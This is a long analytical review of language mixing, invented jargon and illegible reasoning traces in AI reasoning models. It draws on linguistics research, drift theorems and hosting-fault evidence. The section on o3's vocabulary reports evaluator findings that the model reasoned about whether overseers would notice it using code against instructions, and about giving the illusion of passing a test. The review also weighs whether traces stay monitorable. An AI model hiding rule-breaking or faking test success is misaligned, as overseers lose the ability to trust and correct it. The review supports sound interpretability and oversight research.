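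Timing experiments confirm that shared words matter, but the results differ on whether these words speed up or slow down speech. Gullifer, Kroll and Dussias (2013), in *When Language Switching has No Apparent Cost*, had Spanish–English bilinguals read sentences that alternated between the two languages and name a marked word in each. The bilinguals named cognates faster than other words in both languages. *Cognate Costs in Bilingual Speech Production* reports that cognates can also slow speakers down when they switch between languages.

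Mathematical traces contain many tokens, such as "x", "sin" and "= 3", that are the same in Chinese and English solutions, and either language could plausibly follow them. If shared tokens trigger switches in models, switches should be more common just after a formula than elsewhere. But formulas often end a line, and a new line may be a likely place for a switch anyway, so researchers would have to compare positions of the same kind.

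Wang and colleagues find that models mix languages more in science and mathematics than in other subjects. This fits the prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that those subjects are harder for the models. Li and colleagues remove formulas before they count switches, which is sensible for identifying languages but discards the information this test needs.

### Where grammar allows a switch

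Speakers who code-switch follow patterns in where they switch. Poplack (1980), in *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL*, proposed the best-known rule, the equivalence constraint. Under this rule, people tend to switch where the words on both sides come in the same order in both languages. The Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences, in *Five surprising truths about language mixing*, gives the example of the English "him", which follows the verb, and the Spanish "le", which comes before it. Because the orders conflict, the constraint predicts that speakers will tend not to switch between the verb and the pronoun, but can switch before or after the whole phrase.

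Her second rule, the free-morpheme constraint, forbids switches between a word's stem and its ending unless the stem has taken on the sounds of the other language. Speakers can say "flipeando", from the English "flip", because they pronounce the whole word as Spanish, but they don't say "runeando" with an English-sounding "run" and a Spanish ending.

In *The second decade (1973–1983)*, Poplack (2013) calls the 1980 article the most cited in the history of the journal *Linguistics* and acknowledges that critics have attacked it ever since. One objection is that matching word order isn't enough to make a switch acceptable. Spanish–English bilinguals accept "The students habían visto la película italiana" ("had seen the Italian film") but reject "The students had visto la película italiana". The equivalence constraint allows both, because English and Spanish both put "had" before "seen".

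Carol Myers-Scotton's alternative gives the two languages unequal roles. The matrix language supplies the word order and most of the grammatical words and endings, and the other language contributes mainly content words. In 你是 full-time 学生吗 ("are you a full-time student?"), from the students' posts, Chinese is the matrix language because it supplies the word order and the question particle 吗, while English supplies one adjective.

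Traces that follow these rules should switch mostly at permitted points, and one language should provide the grammar of each mixed sentence. One of Li and colleagues' examples fits this pattern, but another seems to break it. In "the ratio of 相似 triangles", English provides the grammar and Chinese provides one adjective, which comes before its noun in both languages. In the Chinese trace that adds "which is 3" after a distance, the English clause follows the noun it describes, whereas Chinese normally puts such a clause before the noun.

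A test would have to allow for chance. Chinese and English word order agree at many points, so most randomly placed switches would also be allowed. If 85% of the word boundaries in a text permit a switch, the probability that 20 random switches all fall on permitted ones is:

0.85²⁰ ≈ 3.9%

Twenty correct switches would therefore be only modest evidence that a model follows the constraint. Pairing English with Japanese or Hindi would give a sharper test, because those languages, unlike English, put the verb at the end. Researchers would need to exclude phrases the model quotes from the prompt, since a quoted phrase keeps its own grammar.

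Even if models switched almost entirely at permitted points, that wouldn't show that they switch as people do. A model trained on grammatical text in two languages gives low probabilities to words that fit neither grammar, so it should favour those points without any special ability to mix. Frequent switches at forbidden points would be more informative, because they would suggest that the mixing is closer to noise. The free-morpheme constraint would be especially easy for a model to break, because its tokens often split words in places unrelated to stems and endings. Llama-2 wrote 珠my朗ma峰 for Everest after Tang and colleagues disabled its Chinese neurons, but that model was damaged and wasn't writing a reasoning trace.

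### Exact numbers and the language of learning

Most research on code-switching concerns word choice, but a 2001 study by Elizabeth Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin asked whether some knowledge depends on the language in which a person learned it. They taught Russian–English bilinguals new arithmetic and facts in one language and tested them in both. The participants retrieved exact numbers better in the language of training. The language made no difference for approximate numbers or non-numerical facts.

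Other memory research has found a similar but less specific effect. *Language switching may facilitate the processing of negative responses* describes studies in which people recalled information less well when they had learned it in their first language and retrieved it in their second. The disadvantage was smaller when they had learned it in their second language and retrieved it in their first.

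This predicts that a reasoning trace will switch towards the language in which the model learned the relevant fact. Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning a model on one set of invented exact facts in Chinese and another in English, asking about both in Chinese, and counting the switches into English. More switches on the facts learned in English would support the prediction. The facts would have to spell out numbers in words, because digits are the same in both languages.

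QwQ-32B-Preview kept switching into English on the Gaokao problems, which it had probably learned to solve in Chinese. This is some evidence against the prediction, but the problems require much more than recalling a fact, so they are a poor match for Spelke and Tsivkin's experiment.

### What Lin and Jurgens measured

To test whether models mix languages as people do, Lin and Jurgens gathered traces from DeepSeek-R1, six models distilled from it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, QwQ-32B, Kimi k1.5 and four smaller models. The 18 prompt languages ranged from English and Chinese to Burmese and Yoruba, and the problems included mathematics, logic puzzles, law, medicine and moral dilemmas.

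The researchers built their taxonomy by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to describe how each trace used its languages, grouping the descriptions by topic with software, and then sorting the groups by hand with the help of linguistic theory. They checked 100 of the descriptions and judged 85% of them plausible. This is a weak test, because a plausible description of a switch's purpose can still be wrong.

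The finished taxonomy has three dimensions:

- **Function** covers translating the prompt, resolving an unclear word, adding a translation in brackets, and keeping a word from the prompt in its original language.
- **Form** covers the size and direction of a switch and which language the model uses for particular jobs, such as the main argument, asides like "Hmm", corrections, technical terms and the final answer.
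- **Coherence** covers fluency, accuracy, and whether a term stays in one language once the model has introduced it.

They also calculated eight metrics. The table gives each metric's value for an imaginary text of nine Chinese words, one English word, nine more Chinese words and one more English word.

| Metric | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Code-Mixing Index | Share of words outside the main language | 0.10 |
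| Multilingual Index | How evenly the languages share the text | 0.22 |
| Integration Index | How often adjacent words differ in language | 0.16 |
| Burstiness | How much the lengths of single-language stretches vary | −0.11 |
| Memory | Whether stretches of similar length follow one another | −1 |
| Matrix language | The language with the most words | Chinese |
| Fluency | How natural the mixing is, from 1 to 3 | rated by a model |
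| Accuracy | Whether the switched words are right, from 1 to 3 | rated by a model |

The Multilingual Index is (1 − Σp²) / ((N − 1)Σp²), where p is each language's share of the words and N is the number of languages. It runs from 0 for a single language to 1 for an even split. Burstiness is (σ − μ) / (σ + μ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the stretch lengths, so it is −1 when all stretches are equally long. Memory is the correlation between the lengths of consecutive stretches, which is −1 here because long and short stretches alternate perfectly.

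None of the eight metrics records whether a switched word was rare, followed a word shared by both languages, or came at a point where grammar permits switching. The fluency rating takes grammar into account, but it gives one score to a whole trace. The matrix language here is the one with the most words, while Myers-Scotton's is the one that supplies the grammar, and these aren't always the same.

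The survey's finding that Chinese dominates traces on Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts may partly reflect which models and problems the traces came from. Fifteen models, 18 languages and seven sets of problems make 1,890 possible combinations. Lin and Jurgens took about 50 traces from each combination they included, so their 7,000 traces cover only about 140. Nine of the 15 models officially support only English and Chinese. If those models produced an unusually large share of the Arabic, Hindi and Thai traces, Chinese would appear more often for those languages regardless of what the prompts contained.

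### Which kinds of mixing go with right answers

In the second part of their study, Lin and Jurgens fine-tuned three models: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-reasoning and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the survey, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used seven languages: Amharic, Hindi, Igbo, Indonesian, Malay, Swahili and Yoruba. They then analysed 80,532 responses from the original and fine-tuned models, allowing for differences between questions, models and languages. The last column converts their estimates into the effect on a response that would otherwise have a 60% chance of being right.

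| Feature of the response | Change in log-odds | New chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| English, not the prompt's language, is the main language | +0.43 | 70% |
| Switched words more accurate | +0.18 | 64% |
| Languages more evenly mixed | +0.18 | 64% |
| Language changes between the reasoning and the answer | +0.15 | 64% |
| Mixing more fluent | −0.07 | 58% |
| Switches more frequent | −0.10 | 58% |

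For accuracy, evenness, fluency and frequency, the change is for an increase of one standard deviation.

The penalty for frequent switching is the closest these results come to a human switch cost. Question difficulty can't easily explain it, because the analysis compares responses to the same question. But a model may switch more when an attempt is already going badly, in which case the switching wouldn't be the cause of the failure. In the original 7,000 traces, switching frequency had no significant effect on accuracy.

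An even mix with few switches means long stretches in each language. Human insertions are much shorter. According to Bhattacharya and van Schijndel, the average stretch of English was two words in the Chinese students' posts and four in the recorded speech. So the mixing that accompanies right answers in models looks more like someone restating a problem in one language and solving it in another than like a bilingual borrowing a word.

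The fluency result also differs from the human pattern. Poplack suggested that code-switching could measure how bilingual people are, since switching without breaking either language's grammar requires knowing both. Among model traces with equal accuracy scores, more fluent mixing went with slightly worse answers, though this doesn't mean that fluent traces are worse overall. Wrong words in smooth sentences, as in the Burmese traces, may partly explain the effect.

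### Trying to teach better mixing

The fine-tuning experiment compared six kinds of training, each with a budget of a million tokens per model and language. Four used worked examples of reasoning. The first set of examples was entirely in the prompt's language, and the second was in English. The third consisted of traces in which a stronger model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, had mixed languages spontaneously. The fourth consisted of English traces with a random half of the steps translated. The other two kinds of training used only translation into English, either of general sentences or of exam questions. A shortage of Yoruba data reduced the planned 126 combinations to 120.

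The two sets of mixed traces test whether switching is a skill. If the stronger model chose its switches well, training on its traces should have had more effect than training on switches placed at random. Neither set had much effect on how the models mixed languages, and neither did the other reasoning examples. Training on general translation had the broadest effects. It made switches less frequent and more accurate, and made the models more likely to change language before and after the reasoning. Lin and Jurgens say this supports their view that translation is a central function of language mixing.

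A simpler explanation is that the model received too few updates from the reasoning examples. If a translation example takes 100 tokens and a reasoning example 2,000, a million tokens holds 10,000 translation examples but only 500 reasoning examples. With three passes through the data in batches of 16, that is about 1,900 updates for translation and 94 for reasoning. The learning rate was also very low, at one millionth, so this few updates may have had little effect. Lin and Jurgens couldn't separate the two explanations because the number of examples depended on the type of training.

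Training on general translation raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.1) in the four languages with the least training text. The change in Hindi, Indonesian and Malay was 3.3 points lower, which implies that accuracy in those three fell by about 1.6 points.

Some of the gain may have little to do with reasoning. The distilled Llama model's score on the Swahili exam questions rose from 16% to 23% after this training, but guessing among the four options would score 25%. The model was probably often failing to give a usable answer at first, and translation practice may have fixed some of those failures.

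### Listeners, identity and the language of thought

People switch languages partly because of who is listening. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel review studies in which bilinguals adapted their switching to their audience, and an eye-tracking experiment in which readers took a switch as a cue that something unexpected was coming. Switching can also express emotion or group membership. Switching in a reasoning trace has none of these uses during RLVR, where nobody responds to the trace as a listener would.

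A model could still reproduce patterns that began as communication, because people wrote its pretraining text for other people. If a trace switches languages before an unexpected word, as a speaker might to help a listener, the model may have copied the habit from bilingual writers. The switch could also help the model, since every later token depends on the trace so far. Replacing the switched word with an equivalent in the original language should affect the answer if the switch was useful, but not if it was only copied.

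Human switches also reflect where people learned their words. About a fifth of the English words in the students' posts, such as "lease", "studio" and "king", were about renting a home or choosing a bed. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel point out that few of the students are likely to have rented alone before they moved to the United States. The equivalent for a model is the language in which a term was common in its training data, which can differ from the language it reasons best in.

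Even in people, a switch between languages isn't good evidence of which language someone is thinking in. A student who writes in Chinese that the laundry room is in the "basement" may use the English word because it came to mind first, suited the reader, or was on the sign. The switch doesn't show that the student was thinking in English. Spelke and Tsivkin learned something about how memory depends on language by controlling the language of learning and the language of the test, and they could not have learned it by watching when their subjects switched.

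## Invented words and broken phrases in traces

Some reasoning traces depart from human language in ways that no bilingual speaker would. OpenAI's o3 writes English words such as "illusions" and "vantage" far more often than people do, often with no clear meaning. GPT-5 leaves gaps where words should be, and a 2026 Claude model has filled long traces with its own jargon. Research on code-switching can't explain any of this, so these traces are useful for studying the effects of training itself. They probably don't all have the same cause, since o3's vocabulary looks mostly like a by-product of training that the model sometimes uses purposefully, while Claude's looks more like extreme shorthand.

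### What the traces look like

Most of what outsiders know about o3's raw traces comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and has worked with OpenAI. In one of its tests, the model fills in a survey about the powers it would like in a later deployment. It then has to copy its answers to a safety board, which rejects models that seem too eager for power. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a podcast episode with the Apollo researcher Bronson Schoen, goes through one of these traces in detail. The model writes about relying on "memory of glimpsed task from vantage of myself". In a list of possible upgrades, the words "makes illusions" appear between internet access and a Python environment.

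"Craft" is the easiest recurring word to interpret. It usually occurs in "let's craft", when the model stops working on the problem and starts writing the user's answer. "Vantage" is harder to interpret. In a trace that OpenAI published in March 2026, the model reasons about whether anyone will notice it using code against instructions, and concludes that "They can inspect vantage of conversation". "Record" would fit there, but not in the phrase about the glimpsed task. "Illusions" sometimes means roughly what it does in English, as when the model considers giving the illusion of passing a test. "Disclaim" often comes just before it, and Schoen thinks "disclaim illusions" is sometimes a bit more coherent than "illusions" alone.

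Schoen informally estimates that o3's odd terms make sense about a third of the time. He adds that these uses are the closest to ordinary English, which are also the easiest for a reader to recognise. If the model consistently used "illusions" to mean something far from the English word, a reader would probably count it as nonsense. The estimate therefore describes how often a person can follow the terms, and they could carry meaning for the model more often than that.

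According to Schoen, the words start out about as rare as in web text from 2017 and become much more frequent as o3 trains on capability tasks. In Apollo and OpenAI's 2025 study of scheming, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. Relative to the length of the trace, the terms are even more frequent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on tests of alignment. The most common term also varies by task, with "illusions" dominating some and "marinade" others. In one trace, the model gets stuck in a loop and writes that it needs to get marinade out of its brain.

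Some of this vocabulary also appears in GPT-5's traces. METR, an independent evaluator of frontier models, published fragments of them, and *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* reprints one. That fragment includes the lines "But forging above ' "." and "Ear illusions.", followed shortly by the clear "Now final code steps:". Schoen says that models from GPT-5 onwards often replace the last word of a sentence with blank space and quotation marks, and he doesn't know why.

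Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, and describes the model's reasoning as denser and fuller of jargon than that of earlier models. During training, Anthropic used other Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts, and found illegible reasoning in a few training environments, over long runs. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* reproduces Anthropic's example, in which the model plays a solitaire card game, apparently FreeCell. Hyphens join almost all the words, and skull emojis mark dead ends.

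A patient card player could decode much of the trace. "K♣→t2" seems to mean moving the king of clubs to the second column, and "{6♠ J♦ 9♥}-FULL" seems to mean that three cards fill the spaces for spare cards. The trace also mixes in German. When the model finds that three cards block one another, it writes "verdammt" ("damn"). The model typically returns to ordinary writing shortly before using a tool or answering a person, so it hasn't lost the ability to write plainly.

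The GPT-5 and Claude examples are unusual passages that the evaluators picked out, so they are weak evidence of what a typical trace looks like. o3's word counts don't have this problem.

### Where the words could come from

The obvious guess is that invented words and broken phrases are a form of compression. Long traces cost money, so many developers penalise length, and a model trained with that penalty might learn to write more densely. Claude's card notation fits this guess, and Belshaw thinks "compression" describes it better than "language". DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with a length penalty, and it drops verbs and the spaces after commas as its traces go on.

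Compression doesn't explain o3's traces well, though. o3 copies whole questions word for word and repeats the same odd terms many times. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, points out that a strong length penalty should have removed this repetition first. A good code also wouldn't use "illusions" for so many things when the vocabulary has thousands of rare tokens that could each have one precise meaning.

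Even DeepSeek's shorthand doesn't reliably save tokens. In a puzzle about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but each abbreviation takes two tokens and each full word takes one. One passage used 92 tokens with the abbreviations and would have used 89 without them. The model seems to be imitating how human notes look. Another model's trace contains a spelling mistake that also suggests imitation, 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("don't know either"). 到 and 道 sound the same, so a person typing Chinese phonetically can easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human text.

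Some of o3's words seem to have acquired new meanings. OpenAI found that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more frequent during capability training and increasingly referred to whoever might be judging the model from outside the task. For example, "scoreboard" might at first mean part of the problem the model was solving, but later it was more likely to mean the system scoring the model. "Redwood", from the safety organisation Redwood Research, became a word for almost anything to do with AI safety tests. Across five such tests, o3 wrote it more often than "OpenAI".

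Much simpler systems have also given words new meanings. *On Language Drift* cites a 2020 experiment by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues in which small language models did this while reinforcement learning taught them to play communication games. But a partner had to understand those models, which gave new meanings some reason to stay stable. In o3's traces, the meanings of the odd words vary with context. Apollo's researchers first hoped to work out what each word stood for, but found that no fixed list of meanings would work. New meanings explain o3's use of "watchers" much better than its use of "illusions".

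The words may instead be left over from training. Because RLVR reinforces whole traces, a word like "marinade" can spread just by appearing in ones that succeeded. Meta's report on CWM, a coding model, describes a similar process in which gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer at first, but can increase later when training reinforces some successful attempts that contain it. This account fits the growth of o3's vocabulary during training and how often o3 uses it on science questions.

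Luck mostly cancels out over many problems, so for a useless word to become thousands of times more frequent, something has to keep favouring it. The word may have a small benefit, or each use in a trace may make it more likely to appear again. The worst repetition may not come from rewards. According to Schoen, versions of o3 from before its safety training already had the strange vocabulary but mostly lacked loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". The safety training included supervised fine-tuning on traces, which may have caused the loops. Deleting strange passages can test whether they affect the answer, but it can't show how the model came to produce them.

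Aimless drift can happen without even an accidental benefit, and Schoen's guess is close to this. He thinks the models have a lot of slack in their reasoning and invent shorthand that nothing corrects. In his view, the repetition comes first, and the model sometimes finds a use for the repeated words later.

The best argument against drift as the normal result of RLVR is that so few models have ended up like o3. People who have read many traces from DeepSeek, Qwen and other families describe nothing comparable. Drift also doesn't explain why o3 and GPT-5 both write "marinade" and "overshadow", since two models drifting independently are unlikely to arrive at the same words. GPT-5 probably inherited them, either from a shared base model or from training on o3's traces, in which case the two models count as one piece of evidence.

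Supporters of the drift explanation reply that other developers have corrected drift, sometimes by accident. DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of a Claude Mythos model's traces to the reward function and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If readable traces earned more reward, the error would have helped keep them readable. The clear English of those models is therefore weak evidence that traces stay readable without training pressure. Schoen finds tidy traces more worrying than messy ones, because a tidy trace may mean that training taught the model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

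That reply is reasonable for any one model, but applying it to every readable trace makes the drift account hard to refute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a better test because it was trained without a language reward. Its developers reported poor readability and language mixing, but no private vocabulary. So RLVR can make traces messier without producing anything like o3's dialect, and something particular to OpenAI's training probably contributed to that dialect.

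The evidence on o3 best fits either leftovers or drift with some later reuse. These explanations are hard to tell apart without o3's training records, because both predict useless words that spread during training. Someone with those records could check whether the words first spread through traces that earned more reward than neighbouring traces.

### A definition of language drift

Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller of Saarland University, who wrote *On Language Drift* (October 2026), wanted to know whether RLVR alone can cause such changes. They define the language drift of a model π as its average distance from human language:

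LD(π) = E over x [ Σ P(z, y | x) · ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, z a trace and y an answer. P is the probability that people would write that trace and answer, and π is the probability that the model would. E averages over prompts that people might write. The sum, over all possible pairs of trace and answer, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it has no upper limit. Nobody can calculate P, but the proofs require only that it exists and stays fixed.

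The formula weights each piece of text by how often people would write it, so the score is high when the model stops writing things that people write, even if it writes nothing that people wouldn't. Suppose people finish a sum with "so the total is 16" half the time and "that makes 16" the other half. A model that always writes the first phrase and never the second would get a high score.

- One model writes "so the total is 16" 99.9% of the time and "that makes 16" the rest. Its drift is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.001) ≈ 2.76.
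- Another model writes exactly as people do half the time and pure nonsense the other half. Its drift is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The second model scores much lower, although half of its output is unreadable. Swapping P and π in the formula would reverse the order. If people wrote that nonsense once in a billion times, the swapped scores would be about 0.69 for the first model and 9.7 for the second. Sullivan and Koller compare their measure to forgetting, and it measures how far a model has lost the ability to write like a person, but it is much less suited to detecting "disclaim disclaim illusions".

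### What the theorems prove

The paper proves three theorems about training that rewards only the final answer:

1. RLVR can lead to any amount of drift, whatever model it starts from.
2. SFT can't lead to more than a fixed, finite amount, which depends on the starting model and the examples.
3. Whatever limit a developer sets on drift, some higher limit allows a higher expected reward.

In the first theorem, an RLVR run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. The proof uses a hypothetical model that answers every question with the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the starting model never lowers the expected reward, but the drift grows without limit.

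The proof shows that such a sequence exists. It doesn't involve any training algorithm, and a real one would have to sample these traces to find them, which would almost never happen. The hypothetical model also gets the right answer after any nonsense, whereas real models' answers depend on what they have written. In Sullivan and Koller's tests, giving RLVR-trained Qwen models a trace from a different question lowered the probability of their original answer by about 0.9. They acknowledge that RLVR permits drift but doesn't itself cause it, and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

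The second theorem holds because SFT pulls the model towards a fixed set of examples, which are a fixed but possibly large distance from human language. A model trained on o3's traces, for example, will learn to write "vantage". The limit in the proof also depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the examples. Over all possible texts, this ratio could be enormous, so the guarantee may be very loose in practice. If Schoen is right that o3's loops appeared after its safety training, SFT may have made that model's traces stranger.

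The third theorem is the most alarming because it implies that developers can't limit drift without giving up some performance. This is true under the paper's definition of drift, but it can be true even if the traces don't change, because the definition also covers answers. People sometimes get a problem wrong, so a model that always gets it right counts as infinitely far from them.

Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong answer. Suppose also that a model writes exactly the same traces as people, and its error rate doesn't depend on the trace. Its drift is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/(1 − q)) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/q), where q is the model's error rate.

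| Model's error rate | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 |
| 0.0001% | 1.06 |

Drift rises towards infinity as errors disappear, but a reader would see no difference in the reasoning. In this example, limiting drift to 1 would still allow about one error in half a million.

Sullivan and Koller recognise that the theorem can hold because of the answers alone, but argue that this should still count as language drift. On a problem that most people get wrong, human-like traces mostly lead to wrong answers. If a model writes such traces but answers correctly, the traces no longer mean what they used to.

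That is a fair point about such a model, but a model can also improve by learning from people's best work. If 30% of people's traces on a hard problem are correct, it can learn to write only traces like those. Its drift would be high under the definition because it has stopped making the common mistakes, but every sentence would be ordinary English with its ordinary meaning. The argument is stronger for problems that no person can solve, because a model can't learn from correct human traces there. Even then, a new proof doesn't have to be in a new language, since mathematicians write new proofs mostly in existing words, with some added notation.

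The theorem also doesn't show how much a given limit would reduce reward. The reduction could be so small that no developer would notice it. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, and the paper contains no experiment on the third theorem.

### Training three small models

Sullivan and Koller compared RLVR with SFT on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, using three small base models with only pretraining. After searching for good settings, they trained each model five times with each method, using different random seeds, for a total of 30 runs. For RLVR, they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

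They expected drift mainly when a task is new to a model, because the model then has to discover new behaviour. To estimate how new GSM8K was to the models, they looked at the models' answers before training. The models often solved the problem, then invented further questions and answered those too. They therefore scored the first answer separately from the last, which is the one that counts in training.

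| Model | Only first answer right, untrained | Last answer right, untrained | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

Before RLVR, Qwen could already solve most of the problems it solved afterward, while Llama and Gemma had much more to learn. About two thirds of Qwen's gain came from learning to stop after the first answer.

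Nobody can measure drift directly, so the team measured legibility. They cut each trace off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave each partial trace to a reader model without the question. The reader had to guess the answer that the model that wrote the trace would give, even if that answer was wrong. The outside readers were three small chat models from different developers. In a second test, the readers were siblings, meaning the same base model trained by the same method from other seeds.

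The scores below summarise the difference between the two methods across all cuts. A negative score means RLVR traces were harder to follow than SFT traces. "Matched" columns compare checkpoints with similar accuracy, so a gap can't come simply from one method producing better solvers.

| Model | Outside readers, best checkpoints | Outside readers, matched | Siblings, best checkpoints | Siblings, matched |
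|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

As Sullivan and Koller predicted, RLVR made traces less legible to outside readers than SFT did in the two models that had the most to learn, and made almost no difference in Qwen.

The effect is probably small. The scores are areas under a curve, so their size depends on the unit used for trace length. If each step between cuts counts as one unit, −0.24 is an average gap of about three percentage points in how often readers guessed the answer. If the whole trace counted as one unit, Qwen's 0.56 would mean an average gap of around 60 points, which is hardly possible because even a good reader can't guess much from the first half of a trace.

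The strangeness is also mild. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog and offers a 30% discount. Llama subtracts the discount and gets $70 in its SFT trace. It also gets $70 in its RLVR trace, but writes there that the dog itself costs $100. The wording is confused, but it is all English and contains no invented words. Sullivan and Koller accept that their models' traces were nowhere near as illegible as GPT-5's fragments.

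SFT also had an advantage in the comparison. Its examples were GSM8K's own human-written solutions, a style the chat models had probably seen often, so its traces may be easier to predict because they are familiar. The task was easy for only one of the three models. Qwen is larger than the other two and had different pretraining, so the novelty of the task is only one possible reason for its result. Training a single model on both familiar and unfamiliar problems would be a better test.

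From the sibling scores, Sullivan and Koller conclude that each Llama and Gemma run drifted in its own direction. If so, a model might not be able to monitor the reasoning of a sibling trained on the same data. The RLVR siblings did understand one another less well than the SFT siblings, but SFT runs all copy the same solutions and are bound to resemble one another. Outsiders also understood the RLVR traces less well, so part of the gap between RLVR and SFT siblings may arise because RLVR traces are harder for any reader. In all four comparisons, the gap between RLVR and SFT was smaller for siblings than for outsiders, so some of the drift may have been shared. The runs probably did diverge, but it's too early to say that each went its own way.

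### Whether language mixing counts as drift

In a footnote, Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing natural languages is drift in their sense, because bilingual people do it too. Their definition supports this, since human language includes code-switched text. A model that mixes languages as people would in the same situation therefore hasn't moved away from human language.

A model could still mix languages far more often than people do. Suppose 1% of the traces that people would write contain a switch, half of the model's do, and the two are otherwise alike. The model's drift is then 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64, less than a quarter of the drift for the model that nearly always wrote "so the total is 16". Drift also depends on which people the model is compared with. A Chinese engineering student might well write "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese calculation, but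 someone who knows only Chinese would not.

The footnote conflicts with the paper's suggestion elsewhere that the third theorem may explain why DeepSeek's language consistency reward slightly lowered performance. If mixing isn't drift, the reward didn't limit drift, so the drop in performance can't be evidence for the theorem.

Language mixing and broken language may still have a common trigger. When Apollo tested GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, as 相似 ("similar") does in "the ratio of 相似 triangles". But they were more frequent when the model's reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops.

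## Whether illegible passages do useful work

Some models write nonsense partway through a reasoning trace and still reach the right answer. The nonsense may help, either because it carries meaning that readers can't recover or because writing more tokens allows more computation. A 2025 study seemed to show that such passages help, but a badly configured server probably produced much of the nonsense it examined. Experiments from 2026 give better evidence that meaningless text can improve a model's answers, though only for some models and usually not by much.

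### A 53% fall in accuracy

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and used GPT-4o to score how hard their traces were to read. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces, then wrote coherent final answers. Claude models' traces were easier to follow. Traces became less legible on harder questions, and larger models tended to write less legibly than smaller ones trained in the same way.

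Jose tested whether the illegible text mattered by cutting traces off at a set level of illegibility and making the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. This is probably a relative drop, because R1 answered only 37% of the study's science questions correctly with its full traces. Jose concluded that the illegible portions contribute to performance, and suggested that they might be hidden messages, or leftovers or other artifacts of training.

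### The same model on another server

The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, so most researchers pay a hosting company to run it. Jose's main experiment used a host called Targon. The researcher nostalgebraist had used R1 a lot and found its traces long but fluent. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host, Novita. Both runs removed the answer options from 100 graduate-level science questions, collected three traces per question, and used GPT-4o as the grader.

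| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Jose's paper reported that 29.4% of traces scored 7 or more. The published data gave a lower figure, and nostalgebraist couldn't work out why. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because the share with Novita was zero.

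With about 300 answers per host, the four-point rise in correct answers could be chance, but the fall in wrong answers probably isn't. The difference was largest on the questions where Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more. On those, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. That comparison is a little unfair to Targon, because almost any second run, even on the same server, will look better on questions chosen for how badly the first run went. The overall fall in wrong answers doesn't have this problem.

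nostalgebraist calls the text from badly configured servers "token soup". One of Jose's R1 traces includes the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", which read like random draws from the model's vocabulary. Nobody has identified the fault. Hosts often compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, and Jose remembered avoiding hosts that did so. But Targon and Novita both seem to have used the same 8-bit format, so compression alone can't explain the difference. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, which leaves no official version to compare them with.

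### How a fault can look like a private language

A server that makes arithmetic errors can produce random words even with greedy decoding. Suppose the right token's logit is 15 higher than a typical token's, and the server adds a random error to each of 100,000 logits. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the largest will be about 4.4, and the server will nearly always pick the right token. If the standard deviation is 5, the largest error will be about 22, and the server will usually pick an unrelated token.

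Random errors can also create patterns that look meaningful. Like language switches, bursts of gibberish are more likely in longer texts. If each token had a 0.02% chance of starting a burst, 4% of 200-token answers would contain one, compared with 33% of 2,000-token traces and 86% of 10,000-token traces. Gibberish would therefore be more common on harder questions, which usually lead to longer traces, while most final answers would be clean. Jose found both patterns. An intermittent fault would produce them if the model recovered after each burst, though they could easily suggest that the model uses a private language only for hard reasoning.

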